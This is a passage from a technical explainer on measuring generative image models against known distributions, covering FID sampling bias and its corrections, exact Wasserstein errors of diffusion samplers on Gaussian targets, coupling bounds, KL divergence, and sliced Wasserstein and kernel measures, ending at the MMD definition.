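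Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, looked for the same problem in trained generators. They treat FID as a smooth function of averages over N generated images. Expanding such a function gives

average FID with N images = true FID + K/N + terms of order 1/N²

where K depends on the generator. They plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs and found nearly straight lines with very different slopes. These GANs produce different kinds of image, so their slopes don't show that a realistic comparison would go wrong. A more relevant test used two copies of DCGAN, an early GAN design, with the same architecture but separate training runs. Which of the two had the better FID depended on N.

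Chong and Forsyth go too far in concluding that one should never compare generators by FID at a finite sample size. Kubaty and colleagues trained the same generator on differently encoded versions of a set of images, and the biases at 50,000 samples differed by only 0.003. Two of these versions had FIDs of 12.05 and 10.90, so the bias did not affect their ranking. The bias depends on how widely a model's features spread, and model A and model B above differ far more in that spread than these versions do.

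Matching sample sizes is still the usual precaution. *HistoFID* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated pathology images, notes that the bias depends on the model and controls for it by using equal sample sizes. This gives every model the same N in K/N, but K can differ between models.

### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

If FID is a straight line in 1/N, one can extend the line to 1/N = 0, where the sample would be infinite. Chong and Forsyth call the result FID∞ and compute it as follows:

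1. Generate 50,000 images and extract their Inception features once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at equal intervals from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, shuffle the features, take that many of them, and compute FID against the fixed reference moments.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 FIDs as a function of 1/N.
5. Read off the height of the line at 1/N = 0.

Spacing the points evenly in N worked better than spacing them evenly in 1/N, because even spacing in 1/N put most of them at small sample sizes, where FID is noisiest.

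They tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were accurate over 50 runs per generator. But 1/100,000 is only halfway from 1/50,000 to zero, and they had no true value to check the rest of the extrapolation against. The true values are known in Bińkowski and colleagues' example, where a line through the estimates at 50,000 and 100,000 samples gives 1,122.3 for model A and 1,116.6 for model B. Both are within 2 of the true values, and the models are now in the correct order.

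Extrapolation also amplifies noise, because it multiplies differences between noisy FIDs. Chong and Forsyth reduce the noise by feeding the generator *Sobol points*, which cover the space of inputs more evenly than random draws. For BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet photographs, this lowered the standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images from 0.056 to 0.042.

A more serious limit is that FID may not be linear in 1/N. Chen and colleagues prove that straight-line extrapolation can leave a bias of order d³/N². They show the effect with their 5,000-dimensional Gaussians, where the true FID is 5.

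| Method, with 100,000 samples | Average estimate | Standard deviation over 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37.86 | 0.014 |
| Straight line in 1/N | −9.13 | 0.032 |
| Quadratic in 1/N | 6.92 | 0.029 |
| Cubic in 1/N | 4.75 | 0.045 |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | 4.90 | 0.116 |

The straight line gives a negative squared distance because its smallest subset had 5,000 points, as many as there are dimensions, and the expansion in 1/N works poorly there. The bias at 5,000 points is about 790, whereas the 1/N term alone would give about 650. FID therefore curves upward as 1/N increases, which makes the fitted line too steep and its intercept too low. The problem is less extreme with Inception features, since most of their variance lies along far fewer than 2,048 axes. Even so, it is worth plotting the 15 FIDs before trusting the intercept.

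### Corrections from 2026

Chen and colleagues propose two alternatives. VALE extends the extrapolation to higher powers of 1/N and gives more weight to large subsets, whose FIDs are less noisy. Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), in the last row of the table, is meant to prevent the bias.

Squaring a sample average overestimates the square of the mean on average, because the error in the sample average gets multiplied by itself. Splitting the sample in two and multiplying the two averages removes this bias, because their errors are independent and the product of the errors averages zero. RTD applies the same idea to covariance matrices. It uses part of the sample to get a rough covariance, expands the Gaussian formula in powers of the remaining error, and estimates each power by combining separate groups of samples. It leaves out the highest powers, so a small bias remains.

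For a fixed accuracy, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows as d² without correction, as d^1.5 with straight-line extrapolation, and as d with RTD. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on RTD's rate. The proofs assume Gaussian features.

They also tried the corrections on seven ImageNet generators. The true FIDs are unknown here, so they compared estimates from 50,000 images with reference values from 300,000. They computed the reference values in three ways: without correction, with FID∞ and with RTD. Even at 300,000 images, the uncorrected FIDs were noticeably higher than the corrected ones. On Inception features, RTD had the lowest average error against all three sets of reference values. A quadratic version of VALE was as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. Agreement with a larger sample is weaker evidence than the Gaussian experiment, especially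 when the reference value is a corrected estimate.

Kubaty and colleagues derive a formula for the coefficient of 1/N instead of fitting a curve. They estimate the coefficient from the variances and products of the generated features, divide it by N, and subtract the result from the FID. For the generator LlamaGen GPT-B, the FID with 50,000 images was 5.20. The estimated coefficient was 28,652, so the correction was 28,652/50,000 = 0.57 and the corrected FID was 4.63.

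That figure applies when the sample contains exactly 50 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Picking each image's class at random instead makes the class frequencies vary, which raises the coefficient to 34,131 and FID by about 0.11. Two evaluations of the same generator with the same number of images can therefore have different biases.

The correction can matter much more for reconstruction FID. Each reconstruction is made from one of the reference images, so the two samples are dependent. An unusual photograph usually has an unusual reconstruction, so much of the sampling error cancels, and the formula for independent samples would overcorrect. Kubaty and colleagues derive a separate formula for such pairs, in which the bias is zero if the reconstructions are perfect. For one of the best image encoders they tested, the measured FID was 0.54 with 50,000 images. The bias, estimated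 by extrapolation, was about 0.38, and the corrected FID was 0.17.

In one of their tests, the correction reversed the conclusion. They changed how an encoder called TiTok chooses its codes and evaluated its reconstructions of 5,000 COCO photographs. FID improved from 9.31 to 8.88, but the corrected FID got 26% worse. A correction based on 5,000 images is less reliable than one based on 50,000, though the increase in corrected FID was 4.5 times its standard error.

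### What exact reference moments change

When the true distribution is known, a researcher can use its exact mean and covariance instead of a reference sample, which removes the reference sample's share of the bias. For N(0, I) with d = 2,048 and n = 50,000, this reduces the bias from 42 to 21. The remaining 21 comes from the model's sample, so knowing the true distribution doesn't remove it.

Even when the distribution over pixels is known, the exact moments of its Inception features usually can't be computed, but they can be estimated closely by sampling a very large reference set from that distribution. In the N(0, I) example, five million reference points would add only 0.2 to the bias.

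Subtracting the same-distribution baseline from every model's FID cannot correct a ranking, since it lowers every score by the same amount. In Bińkowski and colleagues' example, the baseline at 50,000 samples would be about 16. Subtracting it would overcorrect model A, whose bias is 10.7, and undercorrect model B, whose bias is 21.4. Correcting each model separately, by extrapolation or with a formula, avoids this problem.

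None of these corrections makes FID sensitive to differences beyond the mean and covariance. When the true distribution is N(0, I) in 2,048 dimensions, the features are the coordinates themselves, and each sample has 50,000 points, a perfect model and the earlier coin-tossing model both have an expected FID of about 42. Their squared W2 distances from the true distribution are 0 and 828. Removing the bias completely would give both models an FID of 0.

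## What did the measures show for a diffusion model trained on a known Gaussian?

Pierret and Galerne compared two ways of sampling from a diffusion model whose target is their Gaussian texture distribution. One method has the lower exact W2 error with the exact denoising formula, but the other has the lower estimated error with the trained network.

### Why a Gaussian target gives exact errors

A diffusion model relies on a process that gradually destroys data. Between time 0 and time T = 1, the process shrinks each image towards zero and adds Gaussian noise until almost nothing else is left. If the true distribution has variance λ along some axis, the variance at time t is

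λ_t = e^(−2B_t) λ + 1 − e^(−2B_t)

where B_t is the total amount of noising up to time t. In the texture experiment described below, B_T is about 5.03, so an axis with variance 100 ends with a variance of 1.004.

To generate an image, the model starts from noise and runs the noising process backwards. This requires the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images at time t, which points towards more probable images. The model can follow the score while adding fresh noise (the *backward SDE*, or stochastic differential equation) or without adding any (the *probability flow ODE*, or ordinary differential equation). With the right starting distribution and no numerical error, both methods give the true distribution.

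Nobody has a formula for the score of a distribution of photographs, so a network has to learn it from noisy examples. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ_t along an axis, the log-density along that axis is −x²/(2λ_t) plus a constant. The score is its derivative, −x/λ_t, which is linear in x. Pierret and Galerne prove that only Gaussian distributions have a linear score.

With a linear score, each step of the sampler multiplies the current value by a number and may add Gaussian noise. The output therefore stays Gaussian and keeps the principal axes of the true distribution, and one only has to track a single variance per axis. The Euler–Maruyama method (EM), the simplest way to follow the backward SDE in small steps, changes the variance v of an axis to

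(1 + h(1 − 2/λ_t))² v + 2h

where h is the length of the step times the rate of noising. After the last step, the axis-by-axis sum gives squared W2 exactly. This calculation needs no generated images. On an axis with λ = 1, for example, λ_t is always 1 and the variance should never change. With 50 steps, the first step has h = 0.2 and turns a variance of 1 into 0.64 + 0.4 = 1.04. With 1,000 steps, h is 0.01 and the result is 1.0001. Each step's error is 400 times smaller but there are 20 times as many steps, so the total error falls roughly in proportion to the step length.

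### Four sources of error

Pierret and Galerne distinguish four errors:

- *Initialisation error*: the sampler starts from N(0, I), but the noised data at time T only approximately follow that distribution.
- *Discretisation error*: the sampler takes a finite number of steps.
- *Truncation error*: the sampler stops at a small time ε instead of 0, because the score −x/λ_t grows without limit on an axis where the true variance is zero.
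- *Score approximation error*: the network's score differs from the exact one.

The exact score makes it possible to study the first three separately. Pierret and Galerne did this for the Gaussian with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its samples have no recognisable structure, but its variances are those of real images. The table gives the exact W2 for EM and for two methods that follow the ODE. Euler's method uses the slope at the start of each step, and Heun's method averages the slopes at the start and end.

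| Errors included | EM | Euler | Heun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation only | 0.00067 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Truncation only, ε = 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Discretisation only, 1,000 steps | 0.16 | 0.10 | not given |
| All three, 50 steps | 4.68 | 1.79 | 0.59 |
| All three, 250 steps | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| All three, 1,000 steps | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The SDE has the smaller initialisation error because its fresh noise gradually replaces the starting point. On an axis with λ = 1, the SDE multiplies a mistake in the starting point by e^(−5.03), shrinking it to 0.7% of its size, while the ODE leaves it unchanged. Pierret and Galerne prove that, before discretisation, the SDE's initialisation error is never larger than the ODE's for any Gaussian target.

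One error can offset another. Heun's total error at 250 steps is 0.15, less than the 0.18 from truncation alone. Stopping early leaves the narrow axes slightly too wide, and Heun's steps narrow them. Going from 250 steps to 1,000 reduces this offset, so Heun's result gets slightly worse.

Pierret's later slides, *A Precise Examination of Diffusion Models via Their Application to Gaussian Distributions* (2025), also cover samplers that add more or less fresh noise than the SDE. More noise reduces the initialisation error but makes the equation harder to approximate in a finite number of steps, so the best amount seems to lie between the ODE's and the SDE's. The slides repeat the CIFAR-10 table with nearly the same values, except for Heun's method at very small stopping times. With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the method's error is 0.09 in the slides and 0.38 in the paper. At ε = 0.001, the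 two sources agree closely, and Heun's method has the lowest total error at every number of steps.

### The texture experiment

To study the fourth error, Pierret and Galerne trained a network on their Gaussian distribution of 256 × 256 colour textures. They used a U-Net, a standard image architecture, and an existing training recipe for face photographs of the same size. They then generated images with EM and with Heun's method, using the trained network for the score, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001 in both cases.

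With the exact score, W2 is 5.16 for EM and 3.73 for Heun. In both cases, about 97% of the squared error is faint noise along 131,072 of the 196,608 principal axes, where the true textures have no variance. Stopping at ε = 0.001 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.0105 on each of these axes, which gives a distance of √131,072 × 0.0105 ≈ 3.8 over all these axes. EM's last few steps are too coarse and leave about 0.014 instead, which gives 5.1.

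Stopping earlier or later changes this noise, but Heun's method becomes unstable if ε is too small. At ε = 0.00001, the last of 1,000 steps should shrink the deviations on the empty axes about tenfold. Heun's method instead multiplies them by about −11, because it evaluates the score at the end of that step, where the score is very large, and the exact W2 is then 40.

The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* compares learned scores with exact scores for simple distributions and finds that, at moderate to high noise, the learned score is mostly the linear score of a Gaussian. Gaussian calculations are therefore informative about early sampling for real images, when the noise is high. In the texture experiment, however, the exact error comes mainly from the end of sampling, when the noise is low.

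### How the empirical distance works

For the trained network, Pierret and Galerne estimate W2 from 50,000 generated images as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each image, which separates it into 65,536 spatial frequencies with three colour channels each.
2. At each frequency, project the three colour values onto three known perpendicular directions. The true textures vary along one of these and not along the other two.
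3. Average the squared length of each projection over all the images. After rescaling, this estimates the model's variance in that direction.
4. Subtract the true standard deviation from the estimated one in the first direction and square the difference. Add the full estimated variances in the other two directions, where any variance is an error.
5. Add up the results for all frequencies and take the square root.

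(The appendix divides by 3 × 256² in the rescaling step. The correct factor is 256², as otherwise all the variances would come out at a third of their proper size. The published results for the exact score are right, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.)

Knowing the axes makes the estimate feasible because it leaves only 196,608 variances to estimate. The full covariance matrix has about 19 billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 50,000 images.

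The result equals W2 if the model distribution is Gaussian, has mean zero and has the same principal axes as the true distribution. All three conditions hold with the exact score. The table shows how closely the estimates match the exact values in that case. The ± values are standard deviations over 25 sets of 50,000 images.

| | EM, exact score | Heun, exact score | EM, learned score | Heun, learned score |
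|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact W2 | 5.16 | 3.73 | unknown | unknown |
| Empirical W2 | 5.1630 ± 0.00007 | 3.7323 ± 0.0002 | 15.6 | 56.7 |
| FID | 0.0891 ± 0.0008 | 0.0447 ± 0.0006 | 1.02 | 19.4 |

With the learned score, the outputs need not meet any of the three conditions. Pierret and Galerne point out that the empirical W2 then underestimates the true distance, because it is computed as if the outputs were Gaussian with the same axes. This follows from the axis-by-axis bound and Gelbrich's bound derived earlier.

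Assuming a zero mean can also hide an error, because the estimate uses the average squared projection without subtracting the model's mean. If the true distribution on some axis is N(0, 1) and the model produces N(0.8, 0.6²), both have an average square of 1. The estimated error on this axis is zero, but the squared W2 is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8.

### Is EM really better with the learned score?

The measured values are only lower bounds on the true distances, about 15.6 for EM and 56.7 for Heun, so they don't prove that EM's distance is smaller. EM's could still be 60 and Heun's 57. For the true distances to be equal, the estimate would have to understate EM's squared distance by at least 56.7² − 15.6², or about 2,970, which is 12 times the squared distance measured. Such a large error seems unlikely but remains possible. An upper bound below 56.7 on EM's distance would prove that it is smaller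 than Heun's, and one could get such a bound from an explicit coupling.

The same lower bounds do prove that the network makes both samplers worse, because the exact-score errors are known. By the triangle inequality, replacing the exact score with the learned one moves EM's output distribution by at least 10.4 and Heun's by at least 53. So Pierret and Galerne are right to call score approximation the largest source of error here, regardless of which sampler is better.

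FID also ranks EM first with the learned score. FID is a squared distance, so we compare its square root with the empirical W2. The ratio is 4.4 for the square root of FID (19 for FID itself) and 3.6 for W2. With the exact score, the ratios are 1.41 for the square root of FID and 1.38 for W2.

The two measures agree, which makes the reversal more credible, because the nonlinear Inception features can respond to errors that don't affect the variances along the known axes. But FID gives no upper bound on W2 between the images, so it can't establish the ranking either.

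Pierret and Galerne don't give a baseline FID between two sets of true textures. The sampling bias for the outputs of Heun's method with the exact score can be at most 0.0447, since FID with exact moments is never negative. The learned models may have a different bias, but their FIDs are so much higher that sampling bias is unlikely to explain them. The CIFAR-10 photographs discussed earlier would have a baseline of about 1 at this sample size, and they vary far more than textures from one photograph.

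The sample images are further evidence against Heun's method. Pierret and Galerne show three from each method, and one of Heun's clearly doesn't belong to the texture distribution. Three images are too few to estimate how often this happens, which matters for interpreting Heun's W2 of 56.7. W2 squares the distances, so a small share of very bad images can dominate it even if most of Heun's images are better than EM's. If a tenth of the images accounted for the entire squared distance, each would be about 179 from its match, or 0.40 per colour value.

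Given this evidence, EM is probably closer to the true distribution in this experiment. Pierret and Galerne suggest that EM's fresh noise gradually removes the effects of earlier errors in the score, as it does with errors in the starting point. In their conference poster, they conclude more generally that stochastic methods are more robust to score errors than deterministic ones. The formulas support the mechanism, but one network trained on one texture is not enough to support the general conclusion.

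### What the standard deviations leave out

The very small ± values apply only to the exact-score models, which are fast to sample. For the learned score, Pierret and Galerne generated one set of 50,000 images per method to save computing time, so 15.6, 56.7, 1.02 and 19.4 have no ± values.

The variation between sets of generated images is probably small for EM, but it could be much larger for Heun's method, because a few more or fewer badly wrong images would change the estimated variances. Finding out would require generating several more sets from the same network, or at least dividing the existing 50,000 images into groups and comparing them.

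Both samplers used the same network, so the comparison between them is fair, but one unlucky training run could have produced the whole reversal. A network trained from different initial weights might make smaller or larger errors in the places where Heun's method fails. The gap between 15.6 and 56.7 is large compared with any plausible sampling error, but more images from this network would not show how large it is compared with the variation between training runs.

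### What proved bounds add

The exact calculation is hard to extend beyond Gaussians. Even for a mixture of Gaussians, whose score has a formula, Pierret and Galerne know of no exact solution to the backward equations and no closed form for W2. Theorists instead prove upper bounds that hold for classes of distributions.

Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan (2025), in *Assessing the quality of denoising diffusion models in Wasserstein distance*, prove such a bound for an EM-type sampler. For distributions whose density falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian's in every direction in which they vary, it is

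W2 ≤ [2e^(−T₁) + 7√(6a) h + 4√(6a)(2b + √h s)] √D

Here D is the number of dimensions and h is now the largest step. The user chooses T₁, and a larger value means more noising and longer steps. For a Gaussian, a can be the largest variance along any axis. b is the size of the systematic error in the score, and s is the size of any random error that changes each time the sampler computes the score.

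The bound's second term is proportional to the step size h, and the exact discretisation errors shrink at about the same rate. In the CIFAR-10 example, EM's discretisation error was 0.65 with 250 steps, 0.32 with 500 and 0.16 with 1,000. Several earlier bounds were proportional to √h, so halving the step size reduced them by only 29%. Arsenyan and colleagues also cite a proof that the error for Gaussian targets can be as large as a constant times h√D, so no general bound for this sampler can have a better rate.

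The constants, however, are much too large for the bound to serve as an estimate. Suppose the target is N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the sampler takes 1,000 steps with the exact score. With the best choice of T₁, the bound is 27.8, but tracking the variance step by step, as in the example with λ = 1, shows that the actual W2 is below 0.31. A model that always outputs zero would have a W2 of 55.4, so the bound guarantees only that the sampler's W2 is no more than about half of that.

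Other bounds cover more samplers. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) proves the first W2 bound for Heun's method and shows that EM's error is proportional to the step size when the score is accurate. *Advancing Wasserstein Convergence Analysis of Score-Based Models* (Yu and Yu) compares Euler steps with exponential integrators, which solve part of the equation exactly, and with methods that evaluate the score at a random point within each step.

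Error bounds are harder to prove for a trained network because they need assumptions about the network's errors. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* discusses why W2 bounds also need the learned score to vary smoothly with the input image. *Error estimates of a training-free diffusion model for high-dimensional sampling* (2026) avoids these assumptions by not training a score network. It places a narrow Gaussian around each data point and uses the exact score of that mixture. The remaining errors come from the difference between the mixture and the true distribution, and from the finite number of sampling steps.

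Arsenyan and colleagues found that adding fresh random noise to the score of pretrained image models hardly affected the images. Their bound explains this, because the term with s shrinks as the steps get shorter. The bound doesn't explain why EM did better than Heun with Pierret and Galerne's network, whose error is always the same for a given input. That error belongs in b, and shorter steps don't reduce its contribution.

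To show that EM is the better sampler for the textures, the bound would have to put EM's distance below 56.7. Even if no axis had a variance above 1, the term with b alone would require b to be below 0.0065 per colour value for every possible input image. The exact score is typically about 80 at Pierret and Galerne's stopping time, so the network would have to be accurate to better than one part in 10,000.

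## Which other measures make better use of a known distribution?

A researcher can measure an upper bound on squared W2 for a particular network instead of proving one for many targets and networks at once. Squared W2 is the smallest mean squared distance over all couplings, so any explicit pairing of model outputs with true samples has a mean squared distance at least that large.

The plug-in estimate draws points independently from the two distributions before pairing them, so in high dimensions even the best-matched points are far apart. An explicit coupling generates the points in pairs, usually by computing both from the same random numbers. The average squared distance over n pairs is an unbiased estimate of that coupling's mean squared distance, and its standard error falls as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. If the differences between paired points are Gaussian and spread evenly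 over 100 dimensions, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.4% of the mean squared distance.

### Running one sampler with two scores

Diffusion models offer a natural pairing. Run the sampler twice from the same starting noise, once with the exact score and once with the learned one, and add the same fresh noise to both runs at every step. Each run's outputs follow that run's own distribution, so the pairs form a coupling. The triangle inequality then gives

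W2(true, learned-score model) ≤ W2(true, exact-score model) + √(mean squared gap between paired outputs)

For a Gaussian target, the first term on the right has an exact value.

Take an axis on which the true distribution is N(0, 1). The exact score is −x, and an Euler–Maruyama (EM) step multiplies the current value by 1 − h and adds noise. Suppose the network's score is −x + b, so it is wrong by a constant b. The noise cancels when we subtract one run from the other, and each step changes the gap D to

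(1 − h)D + 2hb

The gap starts at 0 and approaches 2b, so the learned score shifts the output by 2b. The W2 distance between the two output distributions is also 2b, so the coupling gives the exact distance. With the probability flow ODE, the gap grows without limit because each step adds hb and nothing shrinks it. Over the texture experiment's total noising of 5.03, the gap would grow to about 5b, which illustrates how fresh noise can make EM more robust.

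If the network's score is −1.1x instead, the mean squared gap settles at 0.0152, while the squared W2 between the two outputs is 0.0076. The bound is then too large by a factor of 2 for squared W2, and by √2 for W2 itself.

Theorists already use this coupling in proofs. *Beyond Log-Concavity and Score Regularity* (2025) bounds one part of a sampler's error by driving two runs with the same noise, which it calls a "synchronous coupling". In *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, the same choice makes the noise cancel between the exact reverse process and its finite-step approximation. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models* (Strasman, Surendran and Le Corff, 2026) needs stability conditions on the learned process to turn its score error into a Wasserstein bound. A measurement doesn't need those conditions,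 because it records how far apart the two runs move.

For the textures, EM's error with the exact score is 5.16, and the error of Heun's method with the learned score is at least about 56.7. If paired EM runs had a root-mean-square gap below 51.5, or 0.116 per colour value, EM would provably be the better sampler with that network. The experiment needs only the trained network and the exact score, and Pierret and Galerne have both.

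Other targets are harder to handle. For a Gaussian mixture, the W2 error of the exact-score sampler has no formula, so it must be bounded separately. A GAN has no score to replace, so one would need another rule for turning its input noise into a sample from the true distribution.

### When coupling bounds are loose

*Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings* (Biswas and Mackey, 2021) develops such bounds for Markov chain samplers, which approach a target distribution through many small random moves. The method runs one chain for each of the two distributions and uses the same random numbers for both. One test compares N(0, I) with a Gaussian in which neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.5.

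In 100 dimensions, squared W2 between these two is about 14. Independent pairing gives 200, and the plug-in estimate with 1,000 points averages at least 125.7, by the inner-product argument used earlier. Biswas and Mackey's chains follow the slope of the log-density and add noise. For small steps, a short calculation gives a mean squared gap of

(λ − λ′)²/(λ + λ′)

on an axis where the two variances are λ and λ′. This is never more than twice the squared W2 contribution, (√λ − √λ′)². Over all 100 axes it comes to about 26.5. In their simulations, five pairs of chains with 1,000 steps each were enough to beat both alternatives, and the bound stayed informative in higher dimensions.

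The bound is less reliable when the distribution has separate modes. Suppose a model perfectly reproduces two modes 10 units apart, but 1% of the paired runs end in different modes. These pairs alone add 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the squared bound, although the true distance is zero. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* shows how this can happen. When the noise is low, a sampling step can magnify a small difference between two runs. For a target with two points, this effect is strongest halfway between the points. Biswas and Mackey also tested two mixtures with different gaps between their modes. Giving the two chains mirror-image noise produced a tighter bound than giving them the same noise, but neither bound was close to the true distance.

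Papp and Sherlock compared their centred estimator U with a related coupling bound, which pairs copies of the same chain. For a Gibbs sampler in 50 dimensions, U indicated that squared W2 had fallen below 10 after 500 iterations, while the coupling bound took 2,000 iterations to fall that far. For two other samplers, the coupling bound's overestimate of the time to convergence was 3 to 10 times as large as U's. In a financial volatility model, 50 pairs of random-walk chains failed to meet within 100 million iterations, so the coupling method gave no usable bound.

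Papp and Sherlock blame the choice of coupling and suggest that a better one would narrow the gap but not close it. However, U was a valid upper bound in the Gaussian tests only because the chains were initially more spread out than their target. A trained generator may not be, whereas a coupling bound is valid for any two distributions. Since every coupling gives an upper bound, one can also try several and keep the smallest bound, preferably checking it on newly drawn pairs.

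### Comparing densities

When both densities have formulas, one can compare them directly. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the true density p to the model density m is

KL(p‖m) = average of log(p(X)/m(X)) over X drawn from the true distribution

The *reverse KL*, KL(m‖p), averages log(m/p) over the model's outputs. It is large when the model often produces something that should be rare, whereas KL is large when the model gives too little probability to something common in the true distribution. In the running example, where the true distribution is N(0, 1) and the model is N(0.5, 1.2²), KL is 0.116 and reverse KL is 0.163.

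Estimates of KL and reverse KL are simple averages, so they have no bias. With ordinary data, the true density is unknown, so a researcher can estimate KL only up to an unknown constant and can't estimate reverse KL this way at all. Knowing the true distribution removes that obstacle, but the model must also have a computable density, which GANs and other one-step generators usually lack.

KL also isn't measured in units of distance. It is infinite for a collapsed model, however close the model's single output is to the data, and it can't be used for the Gaussian textures because they have no density over pixels. KL does bound W2 in special cases. If the true distribution is N(0, I), then by Talagrand's inequality squared W2 is at most twice the reverse KL. In the example this gives a bound of 0.325, close to the true 0.29. More general bounds of this kind can be loose. The one Biswas and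 Mackey tried on their correlated Gaussian was looser than the bound from independent pairing.

In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) tested FID on images by treating a trained model, Image-GPT, as the true distribution. Image-GPT generates 32 × 32-pixel images one pixel at a time and assigns each image an exact probability. The researchers drew 100,000 images from it, trained new models on 70,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. The new models were four sizes of PixelSnail, which also generates pixel by pixel, and two variational autoencoders, for which they could compute only a bound on the likelihood. They saved each model every five epochs to get a range of weak and strong models to rank.

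The table shows how well other rankings agreed with KL for models trained for 15 to 45 epochs. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the two measures order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs the same way.

| Measure | Kendall's τ with KL | Pairs ordered as by KL |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.89 | 94% |
| FID∞ (extrapolated to an infinite sample) | 0.81 | 90% |
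| Clean FID (standardised image resizing) | 0.79 | 90% |
| KID | 0.78 | 89% |
| FID | 0.70 | 85% |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 79% |

FID followed the large improvements in KL but fluctuated late in training, when KL hardly changed. The better result for FID∞ fits the evidence that sampling bias differs between models, though its lead over Clean FID and KID is small. KL on pixels and a distance between Inception features can rank two models differently without either being wrong, so the disagreements don't show that FID was wrong each time. The study had to leave out GANs and other models without a likelihood, which most need sample-based scores.

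Later tests have built a known ground truth in other ways, such as Chen's altered image features and Pierret and Galerne's Gaussian textures. These tests also work for models without a density.

A trained classifier can be used in place of the densities. Bischoff and colleagues' guide describes the *classifier two-sample test*, in which a network is trained to tell true samples from generated ones. An accuracy of 50% on new samples means the network found no difference. The most accurate possible classifier picks whichever distribution has the higher density at each sample, so a trained classifier's expected accuracy on new data can only understate how distinguishable the distributions are. In Bischoff and colleagues' examples, too few samples or a badly chosen network gave 50% for clearly different distributions. Accuracy also doesn't measure distance, because the best classifier scores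 100% whenever the distributions don't overlap, however far apart they are.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance and MIND

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance requires only sorting and has little sampling bias. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* takes advantage of this. It projects both distributions onto a random direction u of length 1, computes squared W2 between the two projections, and averages over all directions:

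SW2(P, M)² = average over u of W2(u·P, u·M)²

Here u·P is the distribution of the inner product u·X when X follows P.

The squared sliced distance is at most W2²/d, where d is the dimension. Projecting each pair (X, Y) in the best coupling of P and M onto a direction u couples the two projections, with a mean squared distance equal to the average of (u·(X − Y))². For any fixed vector v, the average of (u·v)² over all directions is ‖v‖²/d, because the squared components of v along d perpendicular axes add up to ‖v‖² and the average treats all directions equally. Averaging the mean squared distance over u therefore gives W2²/d. The sliced distance uses the best pairing for each direction, found by sorting, so its square cannot exceed this value.

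So d times the squared sliced distance is a lower bound on squared W2. The bound equals squared W2 if the model only shifts the mean, or only rescales N(0, I). For the earlier pair in the plane, N(0, I) and a Gaussian with correlation 0.9, the bound is 0.27 and squared W2 is 0.61.

To compute MIND, Berthet and colleagues multiply the squared sliced Wasserstein distance between Inception features by 3d, with the factor of 3 chosen so that the values would resemble FID's. With unlimited samples, a third of MIND is therefore a lower bound on squared W2 between the features. With finite samples, MIND is biased upward for the same reason as any plug-in Wasserstein estimate, but much less. For two samples from N(0, I) in 2,048 dimensions, MIND averages about 8 with 5,000 points in each sample, compared with about 42 for FID with 50,000.

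Berthet and colleagues tested MIND on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels:

- With 5,000 images in each sample, MIND reliably gave generated images a worse value than a second set of real ones. FID needed more than 10,000.
- They blurred real images, drew faint squares on them, or mixed in photographs of faces, each at several strengths. With 5,000 images or more, MIND and a kernel measure were equally good at ordering the strengths, and FID was worse in all three cases.
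- During training, MIND with 5,000 images closely followed FID with 50,000, at less than a hundredth of the computing time once the features were available.

These results support using 5,000 images to compare checkpoints, but they don't show that MIND measures the size of the error. Its agreement with FID is weak evidence of accuracy because FID can miss some errors. In a further test that ranked five checkpoints, a sliced version of FID that compares only the mean and variance of each projection did about as well as MIND. Much of the reduction in samples may therefore come from slicing rather than from using the whole distribution.

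Unlike FID, the sliced distance is zero only when the distributions are the same, but it can be very close to zero for distributions that are far apart. In many dimensions, a typical projection adds up many coordinates and looks Gaussian whatever their individual shapes. In the earlier example of N(0, I) in 100 dimensions and the model that tosses a coin for each coordinate, the squared W2 is 40.4, but d times the squared sliced distance is only about 0.004. The same quantity is about 0.6 between two samples of 1,000 points from the true distribution, so sampling error would hide the difference.

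Bischoff and colleagues warn that a reliable estimate of the sliced distance may need many projections when two distributions differ along only a few directions, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to those. For a shift of the mean, the number of projections is a minor problem, since 1,000 of them estimate the squared sliced distance to within about 4.5% in any dimension. However, the sampling bias grows relative to the shift as the dimension d increases, because each projection contains on average only 1/d of the squared shift while its sampling error stays the same.

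*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) applies the sliced distance to features from two newer networks, CLIP and DINOv2. It proves that the number of projections needed for a given absolute error depends on the dimension of the surface on which the features lie, not on the number of features, d. This is less reassuring for long feature vectors than it sounds, because the squared sliced distance itself shrinks as 1/d. The permitted error has to shrink with it, which multiplies the number of projections in the paper's formula by d².

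A known distribution helps in the original data space. Every one-dimensional projection of a Gaussian is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, and every such projection of a Gaussian mixture is also a Gaussian mixture. One can therefore compare the model's sorted projections with exact quantiles instead of a reference sample.

### Kernel measures

A *kernel* k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two points are. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares similarity within the two distributions with similarity between them:

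MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

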